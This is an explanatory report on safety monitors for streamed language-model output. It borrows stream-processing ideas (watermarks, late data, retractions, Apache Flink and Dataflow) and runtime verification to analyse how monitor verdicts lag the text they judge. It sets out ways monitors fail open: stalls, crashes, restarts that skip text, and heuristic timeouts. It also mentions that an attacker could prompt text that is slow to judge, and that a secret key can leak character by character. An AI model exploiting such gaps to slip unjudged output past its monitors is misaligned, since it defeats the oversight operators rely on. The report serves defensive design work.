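# Safety monitors whose verdicts arrive after the AI output they judge

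## Why verdicts arrive late, and how stream processors describe lateness

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public usually run a monitor alongside the model. The monitor is a second program that reads the model's output and judges whether it breaks a rule, such as one against explaining how to make a weapon or revealing a private address. Vendors sell monitors as guardrails, filters or moderators. A monitor's judgment on a given stretch of output is its verdict.

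Judging takes time, and models write fast. If the text is released before the monitor finishes, the verdict arrives late, and the person or program that received the text may have already acted on it. The consequences can be as minor as a reader seeing an insult or as serious as a program transferring money.

Stream processors compute over data that never ends and arrives out of order. Engineers who build them have worked for years on a related problem: they must decide when enough data has arrived to give an answer, and what to do with data that arrives later. They have precise terms for this, most of which apply to monitors with some adjustment.

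### Text that arrives in pieces

Language models produce tokens, which are words or fragments of words, one at a time. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a paper on privacy leaks, gives the standard formula:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ ~ *p*_θ( · | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ᵢ)

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The system draws one of them, appends it and repeats the process. A monitor therefore can't inspect the end of an answer in advance, because it doesn't exist until the model has generated everything before it.

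A long answer can take many seconds to write, and the provider can either send it once it is complete or stream the tokens as they are generated. OpenAI's API waits by default and streams on request. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses* shows a joke arriving in twelve pieces, starting with "Why", " don't", " scientists", " trust" and " atoms". After those five pieces, a reader or a monitor has most of the question but no punch line, so any verdict on whether the joke was offensive would be a guess.

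The first reason verdicts lag behind text is that a monitor needs context. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that many deployments use one monitor for both the user's input and the model's output, although the two jobs differ. The monitor sees the whole input, but only a prefix of the streamed output, the part that exists so far. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SentGuard* that a monitor judging every token as it appears makes unstable decisions and raises frequent false alarms, because the fragments carry too little meaning. Their own monitor, which judges after each sentence, caught 55% of the unsafe answers in one test set within the first sentence and 90% within two. Some of that increase presumably comes from answers that only turn unsafe in the second sentence, which a monitor would still miss if it had to decide after the first.

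A monitor also cannot read the opening of an answer and skip the rest. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled some 29,000 prompts and answers word by word. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, a little under half of the sentences and about a third of the words were labelled harmful, and those words were spread roughly evenly from beginning to end. The word labels are crude, because Li and colleagues marked every noun, verb and adjective in any sentence that a language model had judged harmful. The even spread is still good evidence that a monitor needs to check the whole answer.

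The second reason is computing time. Most current monitors are themselves language models, though smaller ones. The monitor in *SentGuard* has about four billion parameters and takes 36 milliseconds per check on average.

### Three ways to release the output

An application with a model and a monitor must decide when the consumer sees the text. It can hold the text until the monitor has judged the whole answer, release it in chunks after checking each one, or release every token immediately and let the verdict follow.

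Yu and colleagues estimated the delay from the first two by replaying recorded answers at different speeds. Their average answer has 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about ten. Holding the whole answer adds a single check at the end, which makes the answer finish 36 milliseconds later. That figure doesn't include the time the reader waits while the answer is being written. At 80 tokens a second, a 160-token answer takes two seconds to write, and the reader sees an empty screen during that time. For an answer of several thousand tokens, the wait is a minute or so.

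Chunked release adds 576 milliseconds over 16 checks if the model stops after each chunk to wait for the monitor. *SentGuard* avoids the wait with a hidden buffer. While the monitor judges one chunk, the model writes the next into the buffer, and the reader sees only chunks that have passed. At 80 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 125 milliseconds to write, so a 36-millisecond check finishes before the next chunk is ready. The answer ends 36 milliseconds late, just as with full holding, but the first words can appear after about a sixth of a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk in 31 milliseconds, faster than the monitor can judge it, and the total delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures assume every check takes the average time. Delays would be longer on a busy service, where checks queue behind one another, but the replay does not measure how much longer.

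When a developer asks OpenAI's interface for streaming and moderation scores together, the text arrives in pieces and the scores arrive after the last piece. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models advises developers to review the results before they show the output to a user or act on it. With streaming on, a developer can follow that advice only by holding the text back, which leaves little point in streaming it. Li and colleagues describe the same dilemma for any monitor that needs the complete answer, since the application must either risk showing harmful text and withdrawing it afterwards or make every user wait. Their own monitor reads the output token by token and stops the model once it has counted a set number of harmful tokens. This greatly shortens the delay but does not remove it, because an application that shows tokens as they arrive has already shown the ones that led to the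 stop.

A worked example makes the exposure concrete. Let a model write 80 tokens a second, let the application release each token at once, and let the verdict on any token come two seconds after the token itself. Then at every moment of a long answer there are

80 tokens per second × 2 seconds = 160 tokens

that the consumer has and the monitor has not yet judged. That is as long as the average answer in *SentGuard*'s test, so an answer of ordinary length would be out in full before the first verdict arrived.

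The writing speed is realistic. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, a news item, gives 78.1 tokens a second for the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, lists 54 for the fastest version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and at that speed a two-second lag would leave 108 tokens unjudged. The two-second lag is an assumption. A lag of 36 milliseconds would leave only about three tokens unjudged, but a larger monitor, a queue, or a wait for the end of a paragraph could easily stretch the lag to seconds. A person needs perhaps half a minute to read 160 tokens and may well not have reached the bad part when the verdict comes, but a program that runs each command as it arrives has no such delay.

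### Event time, processing time and the watermark

Stream processors distinguish event time, when something happened, from processing time, when the system saw it. Tyler Akidau, in O'Reilly's *Streaming 101*, illustrates the gap with a plane full of passengers who use their phones offline for the whole flight and then switch off airplane mode. If one of them watches a video at noon and the plane lands at three, the record of the viewing has an event time of 12:00 and a processing time of 15:00. If the company counts its noon viewers at 12:05, the count will omit this passenger, and nothing in the data available at that time will show the omission.

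The company wants to know when it has received everything from noon. The usual tool for this is a watermark. (This is unrelated to the hidden marks that identify machine-written text, which AI researchers also call watermarks.) In *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems*, Akidau, Begoli and colleagues (2021) define a watermark as a function *w* that takes the current processing time and returns a point in event time. Record *i* arrives at processing time *p*(*i*) and has event time *e*(*i*). The function *w* must have three properties.

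1. Monotonicity: *w* never moves back.
2. Conformance: *w*(*p*(*i*)) < *e*(*i*) for every record *i*. Whatever arrives is newer than the watermark at the moment of its arrival, so the watermark bounds all future arrivals from below.
3. Liveness: *w* has no upper bound. Sooner or later it passes any given point in event time.

Each property rules out a trivial solution. Liveness excludes a watermark that stays at the beginning of time forever, which would never be wrong because no record could arrive from before it, but would also tell nobody anything. A watermark that simply followed the clock would satisfy liveness, but the first delayed record would contradict it. When a watermark that satisfies all three properties reads 12:05, the company can make a final count of its noon viewers.

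The lag is the distance between the present and the watermark, *t* − *w*(*t*). The three properties put no limit on it. Guaranteeing a maximum lag also requires a guarantee that every record arrives within a fixed time. Airline passengers' phones offer no such guarantee, since someone may leave a phone in a drawer for a week. A watermark that waited for every phone would not advance during that week.

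In practice, many watermarks are estimates. Akidau and colleagues call a watermark conformant if later arrivals never contradict it, and non-conformant, or heuristic, if they can. A record that arrives behind the watermark is called late data.

When a record arrives late, the system can ignore it or revise the result. Allowed lateness sets how long revision stays possible. In an example from Apache Flink, an open-source stream processor, a window (a stretch of event time over which the system computes one result) runs from 12:00 to 12:05 with an allowed lateness of one minute. Flink keeps the window until the watermark passes 12:06. The extra minute is measured by the watermark's progress, so it can last a second or an hour on the wall clock. Flink excludes records that arrive after that from the window, and its reference entry for *allowed_lateness* lists a default of zero.

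If the system revises a result, it needs to tell whoever used the old one. A retraction is a message that withdraws an earlier result so that its consumers can undo what they built on it. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a system adds up the numbers in a two-minute window. The system receives a 5 and issues the sum 5 when the watermark passes. Then a 9 arrives late, and the system issues a new sum of 14. A second program that adds up the sums from all windows would now count both 5 and 14, for a total of 19, unless a retraction first removed the 5.

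Stream processing involves the same tradeoff between speed and accuracy as monitoring. In Apache Flink's tutorial *Streaming Analytics*, the developer can wait briefly and risk a wrong result, wait longer for a better-informed one, or issue a quick result and correct it as late data comes in. Holding text until the verdict arrives corresponds to the second option. Releasing text immediately and withdrawing it later resembles the third, except that someone may already have read the text, whereas a wrong value in a database can be replaced.

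### From late data to late verdicts

Stream processors use these terms for late data, but here the output arrives promptly and in order, and the verdicts are late. To apply the terms, we treat each verdict as a record and define its "event time" as the position in the output that it concerns.

| Term | In a stream processor | For a safety monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A report of an event | A verdict on a stated stretch of output |
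| Event time | When the event happened | The position in the output where that stretch ends |
| Processing time | When the system receives the record | When the application receives the verdict |
| Watermark | No older record is still to come | No verdict on earlier text is still to come |
| Late data | A record from behind the watermark | A verdict on text that the watermark has already passed |
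| Allowed lateness | How long the system still revises a result | How long the application still acts on a changed verdict |
| Retraction | Withdraws an earlier result | Withdraws an earlier verdict, or the text released under it |

The verdict watermark is the position below which no more verdicts will arrive. In the worked example, the model writes token 800 at second 10, and its verdict arrives at second 12, when the newest token is 960. The verdict watermark is then at 800, and the lag is two seconds, or 160 tokens.

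The word "late" has two senses here. The verdict on token 800 is late for the consumer, who has had the token for two seconds, but not in the stream processor's sense, because it arrived before the watermark passed token 800. If the monitor revises its verdict on tokens 700 to 720 at second 15, with the watermark at 1,040, and flags them, the new verdict is late in the stream processor's sense too. A consumer who relied on the watermark and treated those tokens as settled must then decide whether to reconsider them. In the rest of this report, a "late verdict" is one that is late for the consumer, which is the common and dangerous case.

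The three release choices differ in where the released text ends relative to the verdict watermark. In *SentGuard* the watermark moves forward a sentence at a time, and the released text never gets ahead of it. Under immediate release the text runs ahead of the watermark, and the distance between them is the consumer's exposure. A monitor that judges only complete answers, such as the one behind OpenAI's scores, keeps the watermark at zero until the end and then moves it across the whole answer in one step. *The Dataflow Model* describes traditional batch processing the same way, with a watermark that stays at the beginning of time until the system has processed all the data and then jumps to infinity.

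The definitions of watermark, lateness and retraction come from the sources, as do the facts about *SentGuard* and OpenAI. The sources also give some support for using position in place of time, because *The Dataflow Model* treats counting elements in order as a kind of timekeeping, with each element's position as its timestamp. Applying these terms to verdicts instead of records is an inference, and so is the verdict watermark.

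The inference is weaker for text, because later words can change what earlier ones mean, whereas a record of a video watched at noon means the same thing whatever arrives afterwards. "Mix the two and leave them overnight" is fine in a bread recipe, but it may only become clear a paragraph later what the two are. Monitors such as *SentGuard* deal with this by judging the whole prefix again at each step. A verdict watermark at token 800 therefore means that the monitor has delivered its verdict on the text up to that point, but the same 800 tokens may look harmful once there are 900.

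### Completeness, correctness and silence

Even on a fixed piece of text, a watermark indicates only whether the verdicts have arrived, not whether they are correct. Yu and colleagues report that their monitor catches 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, averaged over five test sets, and wrongly flags 7.41% of safe ones at some point. All of these errors could arrive on time, in order and ahead of a conformant watermark. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal to help with something harmful can trigger a false alarm because it discusses the harmful thing. A verdict can also arrive undecided. *SentGuard* has an "uncertain" label beside "safe" and "unsafe", and leaves it to the application whether to keep watching or step in.

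The opposite mistake is to read a missing verdict as a good one. Akidau and colleagues discuss a similar problem in stream processing, where systems raise an alarm when visits to a website drop below some threshold. A low count may mean that fewer people visited or that some records are still in transit. Once the watermark has passed the period in question, a low count means that visits really did drop. Similarly, if a monitor reports only violations, its silence may mean that it has read the text and found nothing, that it hasn't reached the text yet, or that it has crashed. In the worked example, even when everything is working, the monitor is always silent about 160 tokens during a long answer.

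Even when OpenAI's interface returns a result, a program can mistake a missing verdict for a safe one. If the moderation step fails, the field for the scores can hold an error message instead, so OpenAI advises developers to check which it holds before reading any scores. A program that looks only for a positive flag would find none in the error message and continue. Some categories of harm also apply only to text, and if a developer sends an image without text, the model returns a score of 0 for those categories because it did not assess them. The same score would otherwise express complete confidence that the content is harmless.

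A consumer therefore has to distinguish between flagged, cleared and unjudged output. The verdict watermark shows which output is still unjudged. Suppose the monitor in the worked example crashes at second 10, just after delivering its verdict on token 640. An application that checks only for violations can't detect the crash, and by second 20 it has passed on 1,600 tokens, none of them flagged. An application that tracks the watermark can see that it is stuck at 640 while the unjudged stretch grows by 80 tokens every second, reaching 960 by second 20. The watermark also shows when a monitor has only slowed down. If the monitor can judge 60 tokens a second and the stream produces 80, the watermark keeps advancing, as liveness requires, but falls another 20 tokens behind every second.

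## Apache Flink and Google Cloud Dataflow: deciding when data is complete

A watermark means the same thing in Apache Flink and Google Cloud Dataflow, a hosted stream processor, but the two systems find its value in different ways. Akidau and colleagues, including engineers from Google and the Flink company Ververica, described both designs and ran the same program on each. Engineers built these systems for data such as game scores and website visits. The mechanisms and measurements below come from the sources, but applying them to safety monitors is an inference.

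### Estimating the watermark

The estimate starts at the source, where records enter the system. In an example from Akidau and colleagues, a game has web and mobile versions, and a program totals each team's points by hour. The web servers write their events to Apache Kafka, a message log split into partitions, and the timestamps within a partition never decrease. This order makes a conformant watermark possible. The system finds the smallest of the newest timestamps it has read from each partition, then subtracts one unit in case the next event carries the same timestamp.

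Events from phones can arrive out of order. In the example, four points that the blue team scored at 11:59 arrive after the mobile watermark has reached 12:00. The watermark cannot move back, so the points count as late. For sources like this one, the system needs a heuristic to set the watermark.

The simplest heuristic assumes a maximum delay Δ. When a record with event time *t* arrives, the system moves the watermark to *t* − Δ. The sample code in Apache Flink's *Generating Watermarks* sets Δ to 3.5 seconds. Another common heuristic starts a timeout when the first record with event time *t* arrives and moves the watermark to *t* when the timeout expires. Akidau and colleagues found both poor in practice. A constant wait is longer than necessary when the system runs well, but when something goes wrong it is too short and much of the data arrives late. Suppose a monitor usually returns a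 verdict in 50 milliseconds and the developer sets the wait to 500. The application then usually wastes 450 milliseconds per verdict, and if verdicts start taking two seconds, all of them are late.

The better method sets the wait from measurements. The system keeps a rolling histogram of lags, where the lag of record *i* is *p*(*i*) − *e*(*i*), its arrival time minus its event time. It fits a statistical model to the histogram, such as a gamma distribution, and chooses the wait *d* so that

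P(lag ≤ *d*) = 0.999

The watermark then trails the clock by *d*, and the system repeats the fit from time to time. Akidau and colleagues report that this takes considerably more work than using a constant but both shortens the wait and reduces late data.

The extra wait needed to cut late records tenfold depends on the shape of the delay distribution. If delays follow the simplest gamma distribution, the exponential, with an average of 100 milliseconds, the wait is 100 × ln(100) ≈ 461 milliseconds for a quantile of 0.99, 691 for 0.999 and 921 for 0.9999. Each tenfold cut therefore adds about 230 milliseconds. Real delays often have a longer tail, and then each cut adds more time than the one before.

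A histogram of arrivals also leaves out records that haven't arrived yet, because their lag isn't known. If a source stops completely, the histogram keeps showing the short lags from before the failure. The mobile source in the example avoids part of this problem by tracking the timestamps of messages waiting in the queue, but this misses messages stuck on a phone, which haven't reached the queue.

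Deciding when data is complete can be easier with a monitor than with a phone. An application that sends numbered chunks of text to a monitor, and gets one reply for each, can list every verdict still to come. If it has sent chunks 1 to 10 and received replies for 1 to 6, 8 and 9, the verdict watermark is at the end of chunk 6. *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020) similarly describes the low watermark inside a stream processor as reflecting the oldest pending work. The verdict watermark is conformant, meaning that it never passes a verdict still to come, and it requires no statistics. However, if the reply for chunk 7 never comes, the watermark stays at the end of chunk 6.

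An application that won't wait that long has to use a heuristic. A rule such as "if the monitor hasn't replied within 691 milliseconds, carry on" moves the watermark past text that hasn't been judged, and if the application then treats that text as safe, it fails open. A stream processor that reads from phones has to guess whether its data is complete, but the developer of a monitored application can usually choose between waiting and guessing. The application has to guess if the monitor reports only violations, because safe text then gets no reply.

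The same Flink page shows a generator that keeps the watermark five seconds behind the system clock, regardless of which records arrive. If the records were verdicts, that watermark would keep advancing after the monitor crashed. A watermark that trails the newest verdict would be better, because it would at least stop advancing when no new verdicts arrived.

### Passing the watermark on

Most stream-processing programs read several sources and process the records in several steps. The watermark at each step is the minimum of the watermarks on its inputs. If the web scores are complete up to 12:04 and the mobile scores up to 11:58, the combined totals are complete only up to 11:58.

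A step that collects records before it sends a result must also hold back its outgoing watermark. The step that adds up hourly scores keeps its watermark at the start of the oldest unfinished hour, because it will still send a total for that hour. Similarly, a monitor that judges whole sentences should keep its watermark at the end of the last complete sentence, even if it has already read twelve words of the next one.

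Flink sends watermarks as special messages through the same channels as the records. The channels preserve order, and each step finishes all the work a watermark triggers before passing the watermark on. For monitors, the equivalent rule is that a verdict reaches the consumer before the watermark that covers it. Sending flags over one connection and progress reports over another could easily break this rule. An application might learn that the monitor had judged everything up to token 800, release the text, and then receive the flag on token 790.

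Dataflow sends watermarks separately from the data. Each worker durably stores a histogram of the timestamps it hasn't yet processed and reports its own watermark to a central aggregator at regular intervals. The aggregator computes the minimum for the whole step and sends it to the workers of the next step. This design requires an extra trip across the network and extra writes to storage. Because Dataflow also moves work between machines while a program runs, it needs a protocol to ensure that only one worker at a time reports on a given range of data.

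The extra storage helps after a crash. When a Dataflow worker fails, a replacement reads the stored state and continues from there. When a Flink worker fails, the whole program stops, returns to its last checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) and reprocesses everything since then. Its watermarks restart from the lowest possible value, and each step must wait for a new watermark on every input. Akidau and colleagues trace the difference to where the systems run. Google's cluster manager routinely evicts running tasks to make room for more important ones, so Dataflow has to recover often, while Flink's designers expected machines that rarely disappear. The group didn't measure how long either system takes to recover.

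### The benchmark

The group measured how much delay the watermarks themselves add. Their test program generated 24-byte messages, stamped each with the current time, and spread them over 1,000 keys. It then shuffled them, moving all messages with the same key to the same worker, grouped them into one-second windows, and repeated both steps twice more. Latency was the time from the end of a window until the program issued that window's result. Every worker had two virtual processors and 7.5 gigabytes of memory, and Flink saved a checkpoint every ten seconds.

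| What changed | Flink | Dataflow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 128 workers, at 1,000 messages a second | About 100 ms median per shuffle, rising slightly | 500 to 1,000 ms median per shuffle, falling with more workers |
| 10,000 to 100,000 messages a second, with 128 workers | From 105 to 140 ms | Rises, mainly because the shuffle itself takes longer |
| More shuffles in a row | Rises, and faster with more workers | No significant change |

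Flink was faster in the basic test, but the comparison isn't quite even. Dataflow saves each message durably as part of the shuffle, so its figures include that writing time, whereas Flink saves everything periodically in the background. With Dataflow's default settings, every configuration took about three seconds per shuffle because Dataflow batched its watermark updates conservatively, so Akidau and colleagues cut the relevant intervals to ten milliseconds for the reported figures. They suspect that Flink's rise in latency in long programs comes from the number of watermark messages, but have not confirmed it. In a shuffle between two steps of 128 workers each, every worker sends its watermarks to every worker in the next step, over 16,384 channels. They ruled out a saturated network and checkpointing as causes.

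The test used Flink 1.12.1, so its exact millisecond figures are old; version 2.3.0 was released in June 2026 (Apache Flink, 2026). The test program also generated its own messages, so the watermark was conformant and no data arrived late. The benchmark therefore measures the time needed to pass along a good watermark but does not test the harder problem of estimating one.

A 100-millisecond delay is noticeable for a monitor because, at 80 tokens a second, it adds eight tokens to the unjudged stretch. A one-second delay adds 80. An application that combines a few monitors on one machine can avoid nearly all of this delay, since it only has to take the minimum of a few numbers in memory. The distributed versions matter to a company that runs monitors on many machines. Flink's developers have since made the mechanism more general. *FLIP-467 Introduce Generalized Watermarks* proposes user-defined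 marks, and *FLIP-499* treats the event-time watermark as a special case. A developer could presumably use a user-defined mark to carry a verdict position through a Flink program.

### What happens to late data

By default, both Flink and Apache Beam, the programming model that Dataflow runs, discard late records. Discarding takes few resources. Once a step discards everything behind a heuristic watermark, the watermark is conformant for all later steps, so they receive no late data. However, the result may be wrong and may differ between two runs over the same data, depending on which records arrived in time. Akidau and colleagues advise developers at least to count the discarded records, and Flink can send them to a separate output for inspection.

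Discarding late data is much riskier when the data are verdicts. One missing visit hardly changes a count of website visitors, but a single late verdict may be the only one that flags a violation. Late verdicts also may not be a random sample, since long or convoluted passages may take longer to judge. An application should at least log late verdicts so that someone can count the flags among them.

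The alternative is to keep a window open for the allowed lateness and recompute its result when late data arrives. Once the allowed lateness has passed, the result is final (*Aion*, 2020). Beam's documentation gives the example of a monthly bill, with running estimates during the month, a bill at the end, and a corrected bill whenever a late charge comes in.

Recomputing takes memory, processing time and programming effort. A sum needs only one stored number per window, but some calculations need every record to be stored, and if windows overlap, Flink stores a copy of each record for every window it belongs to. The program must also be able to revise its results step by step, and in most systems, including Flink and Beam, the programmer has to make sure that it does so correctly. According to Apache Flink's documentation, programs that use the results will receive several for the same window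 and must either take the duplicates into account or remove them. Because the watermark determines when the allowed lateness ends, a stalled watermark stops Flink from deleting old windows, which then pile up in memory.

Monitored text needs little storage. A million ten-token chunks a day take up roughly 40 megabytes. Acting on a changed verdict is harder, because somebody may already have used the text.

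Allowed lateness is still useful because it lets the developer set the wait for the first result and the period for corrections independently. According to a Packt handbook on Beam, a system that discards all late data can be accurate only if its watermark is very cautious, which makes every result slow. In the exponential example, an application could hold each chunk for 691 milliseconds and accept late verdicts for another 691. One verdict in a thousand would miss the first limit, and only one in a million would miss both. The second limit does not make readers wait longer, so it can be far more generous, up to hours or days if a late flag could still lead someone to delete a file or warn a recipient.

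### Several monitors on one output

Companies often run several monitors on the same text, such as one for violence, one for private data and one for malicious code. If the text has to pass all of them, the combined verdict watermark is the minimum of their watermarks. If four monitors have reached token 800 and a fifth has reached token 300, the text is fully judged only up to token 300.

Even without a breakdown, combining monitors makes delays more common. Suppose that five monitors each deliver 99% of their verdicts on time, and that their delays are independent. The chance that all five are on time for a given chunk is

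0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

so about one chunk in twenty has to wait for at least one monitor. Over an answer of 16 chunks, the average in *SentGuard*'s test, the chance that nothing is late falls to 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. To bring all five on time for 99% of chunks, each monitor would have to be on time 99.8% of the time.

Monitors that share hardware will probably slow down together, so their delays are unlikely to be independent. This has a limited effect, because the share of chunks for which all five monitors are on time can range only from 95%, if no two are ever late on the same chunk, to 99%, if they are always late on the same chunks. Independent delays would put it close to 95%.

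Volume matters too. A service that judges a million chunks a day and sets its wait at the 0.999 quantile should expect

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

late verdicts a day from a single monitor. With five independent monitors, nearly 5,000 chunks a day would have at least one late verdict. These figures assume that the fitted distribution is right. They are also averages, and in practice a large share of the late verdicts might come in a single bad hour, when the monitor was overloaded and the histogram hadn't caught up.

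A stalled monitor is a more serious problem because it stops the combined watermark. Stream processors run into this regularly. A Flink user's 2019 bug report, archived by The Mail Archive, describes a program with eight parallel workers. The slowest had fallen 20 minutes behind the fastest, so the program had to hold 20 minutes of data in memory. Flink can limit the gap by pausing the fast sources until the slow ones catch up. The equivalent for monitored output would be to pause the model.

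Mohale (2026), in *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response*, simulated a stall in a setting close to safety monitoring. The system looks for coordinated attacks on a hospital network, a power utility and an air transport database. Two minutes into the test, Mohale cut off the utility's logs for eight minutes. A watermark set to the minimum across all three sources froze at once, so its lag grew by one second every second. Mohale's own watermark trailed the clock by the 95th percentile of past delays, 1.42 seconds, and its lag stayed at 1.52 seconds throughout. The system raised provisional alerts from the data it had and revised them when the missing logs arrived.

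The lag stayed low because the system had stopped waiting for the utility, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. In the published algorithm, the watermark depends on the delays of records that have arrived, so a source that sends nothing doesn't affect it. For eight minutes, a third of the sources were missing, not the 5% that a 95th percentile suggests, and a rule that needed events from both the hospital and the utility couldn't have fired. The algorithm for provisional alerts also requires 95% of the sources to be reporting, and with one of three cut off, only 67% were. Mohale reports that the alerts went out anyway, so the prototype must have differed from the algorithm. The paper leaves attackers who deliberately inflate delays to future work. The same attack might work on a monitored model if someone could get it to write text that takes unusually long to judge.

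The frozen baseline is also harsher than a well-configured Flink program. Flink lets developers set an idle timeout, one minute in the documentation's example, after which it leaves a silent source out of the minimum. Without that setting, a source that is silent for a harmless reason can still block the program. For example, if a Flink program has more workers than partitions to read, some workers have no input, and Apache Flink's *Add idleness to Kafka Source documentation* notes that newer sources don't mark them as idle automatically.

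An idle timeout is reasonable for a source that has nothing to send, but if a privacy monitor crashed, the timeout would let the application release private data after a minute without a report. It is safer for every monitor to report its progress even when it finds nothing. Dataflow's sources similarly keep publishing a watermark that follows the clock when they have no data. An image monitor attached to a text-only answer could report that it has nothing to judge up to token 800. The application could then treat a missing report as a fault and decide whether to hold the text or release it unchecked.

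Sometimes the consumer doesn't need all the monitors. Akidau and colleagues concede that a slow input can delay calculations that don't depend on it, because a watermark combines all the inputs into one number. An application can avoid this by also keeping a separate watermark for each monitor. A program that runs generated code could then wait for the malicious-code monitor and ignore the one that checks for insults. The separate watermarks also show which monitor has stalled.

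### Restarting a monitor without moving its mark back

A restart can break the rule that a watermark never moves back. In an example from an Apache Flink bug report, the watermark is always the newest timestamp minus 10. Records with timestamps 30 and 35 arrive, the watermark reaches 25, and Flink saves a checkpoint. The next record has a timestamp of 15, so it is late and Flink should discard it. But if the program crashes and restarts from the checkpoint, it loses the watermark and accepts the record. The developers closed the report without a fix. In Apache Flink's *Window operator does not checkpoint watermarks*, Ufuk Celebi describes the same fault, found in another part of the system during release testing.

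Restarts can cause other errors too. When Beam ran on Flink, it used to lose the holds that kept its watermark back, so after a restart it could treat on-time records as late. Apache Beam's developers fixed this. In Apache Flink's *ChangeLogNormalize operator causes unexpected firing of past windows after state restoration*, a user describes a restored program that issued results again for windows the watermark had passed before the restart.

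Each of these faults has a counterpart in a monitor. If the mark falls from token 800 to zero, a consumer that has already acted on the first 800 tokens can't determine whether they are still cleared. If the monitor starts with the newest token and sets its mark there, it skips everything the model wrote during the outage. To avoid both faults, the monitor has to save its progress in the right order and be able to go back and read the text it missed. *Live Adaptation of Dataflow Stream Processing for Hybrid Edge-Cloud Analytics* (2026) states that recovery without data loss requires a source that can replay its input and a checkpoint that includes the position the program had reached. This suggests the following procedure for a monitor.

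1. During normal operation, the monitor delivers its verdict on a chunk, then saves the new mark, and only then publishes it. A published mark is therefore always on record, and the verdicts it covers have always gone out.
2. After a restart, the monitor loads the saved mark and publishes nothing lower.
3. It asks the application for all text after that mark, together with any earlier text it needs as context. The application must have kept both.
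4. It judges the missed text in order and moves the mark forward as usual.

A crash between delivering a verdict and saving the mark makes the monitor judge the same chunk twice. Mohale's system gives each alert an identifier computed from the rule, the subject and the time period, so a repeated alert overwrites the earlier version. Verdicts could carry an identifier made from the monitor's name and the position in the text. But overwriting verdicts is risky, because a monitor based on a language model may give a different answer the second time, and a mistaken "safe" would erase a correct flag. It is safer to keep the stricter verdict until someone has looked at the text.

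The consumer can also ignore any watermark lower than the highest one it has received. This keeps the watermark from moving back, but it can't restore data the monitor has lost. For example, the monitor by Li and colleagues stops the model after a set number of harmful tokens. If it lost its count in a crash, it would start again from zero and let through more harmful text than its limit allows. Such a monitor has to save the count along with the watermark.

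An operator may also start a replacement for a monitor that was only slow, and then two copies report on the same text. Dataflow prevents this by allowing only one worker to report on each range of data. A monitored application could get the same protection by numbering each copy of the monitor and accepting marks only from the newest.

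## Formal runtime monitors: when a verdict on unfinished output can be final

Whether later text can overturn a monitor's verdict depends on the rule being checked. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that studies programs that check whether a running system obeys a stated rule. Its researchers have worked out which rules allow a final verdict on an unfinished run. They developed the theory for ordinary software, so applying it to streamed answers is an inference, except where a source below does so.

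### Safety and liveness

In this theory, a run is a sequence of actions, such as the tokens of an answer, and a rule divides possible runs into those that obey it and those that break it. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can obey the rule. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the example of access control. Once a program has opened a forbidden file, no later action can undo the access.

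A rule is a liveness property if every prefix could still grow into a run that obeys it. An example is "the program eventually closes every file it opens." However long a file has been open, the program might close it in the next step, so no prefix proves a violation. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "cite a source and never print a phone number" combines a liveness property, citing a source, with a safety property, never printing a phone number. A monitor can catch a phone number as soon as it appears, but it can't rule out a later citation until the answer ends.

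### True, false and not yet known

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, write rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for infinite runs with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A monitor only ever has a finite prefix *u*, so its verdict on a rule φ takes one of three values:

- true, if every continuation of *u* obeys φ
- false, if no continuation of *u* obeys φ
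- not yet known, written "?", in all other cases

In one example, a program must not start a thread (a parallel task) before it has finished initialising. The monitor outputs "?" until one of these events happens. The verdict is false if a thread starts first and true if initialisation finishes first. Nothing the program does later can change either verdict. A monitor limited to true and false would have to report a violation or an all-clear before either event, and both would be misleading.

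A verdict of true or false is final because its definition covers every possible continuation of the output. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) calls this verdict persistence. The monitor that Bauer and colleagues construct also reaches its verdict as early as possible, outputting false at the shortest prefix that cannot be extended to satisfy the property.

For some rules, the monitor always outputs "?". One example is "The program returns to its start screen infinitely often", because any prefix can continue either way. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite continuation leads to true or false, and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Every safety property is monitorable, and so is every co-safety property, meaning a rule for which some finite prefix proves compliance, such as "the answer contains a warning".

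Monitorability guarantees only that a final verdict always remains possible. Under a rule adapted from one of their proofs, an agent may read and write files until it submits a report, or it may read forever without submitting one. The monitor outputs "?" forever both for an agent that reads forever, which obeys the rule, and for one that writes forever, which breaks it. For a safety property, an endless "?" would at least imply compliance.

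Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 rules from a survey of real specifications. For 43 of them (44 by another count in the same paper), the monitor had a single state that always outputs "?" (inconclusive). The monitors for the other 54 were small. In the worst case, a monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, but here the number of states stayed in the same range as the length.

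### Three rules on one streamed answer

Suppose a company's chatbot is explaining how to clear a blocked drain. The company's instructions to the chatbot contain a secret 20-character access key. The company has three rules: never print this key, follow every claim with a source, and don't let the whole answer amount to harmful instructions.

"Never print this 20-character key" is a safety property. The verdict turns false when the model prints the key's last character, and it stays false. It can't turn true before the answer ends, since the model might still print the key in its last line. No monitor could correctly report the violation sooner, but that may still be too late. If the application releases each character as soon as the model generates it, a reader already has 19 characters of the key before the monitor can report a violation, and can guess the last one in a few dozen attempts.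 The application can prevent this by holding back text whenever the end of the output matches the beginning of the key. It never has to hold more than 19 characters, and it can safely release everything before them.

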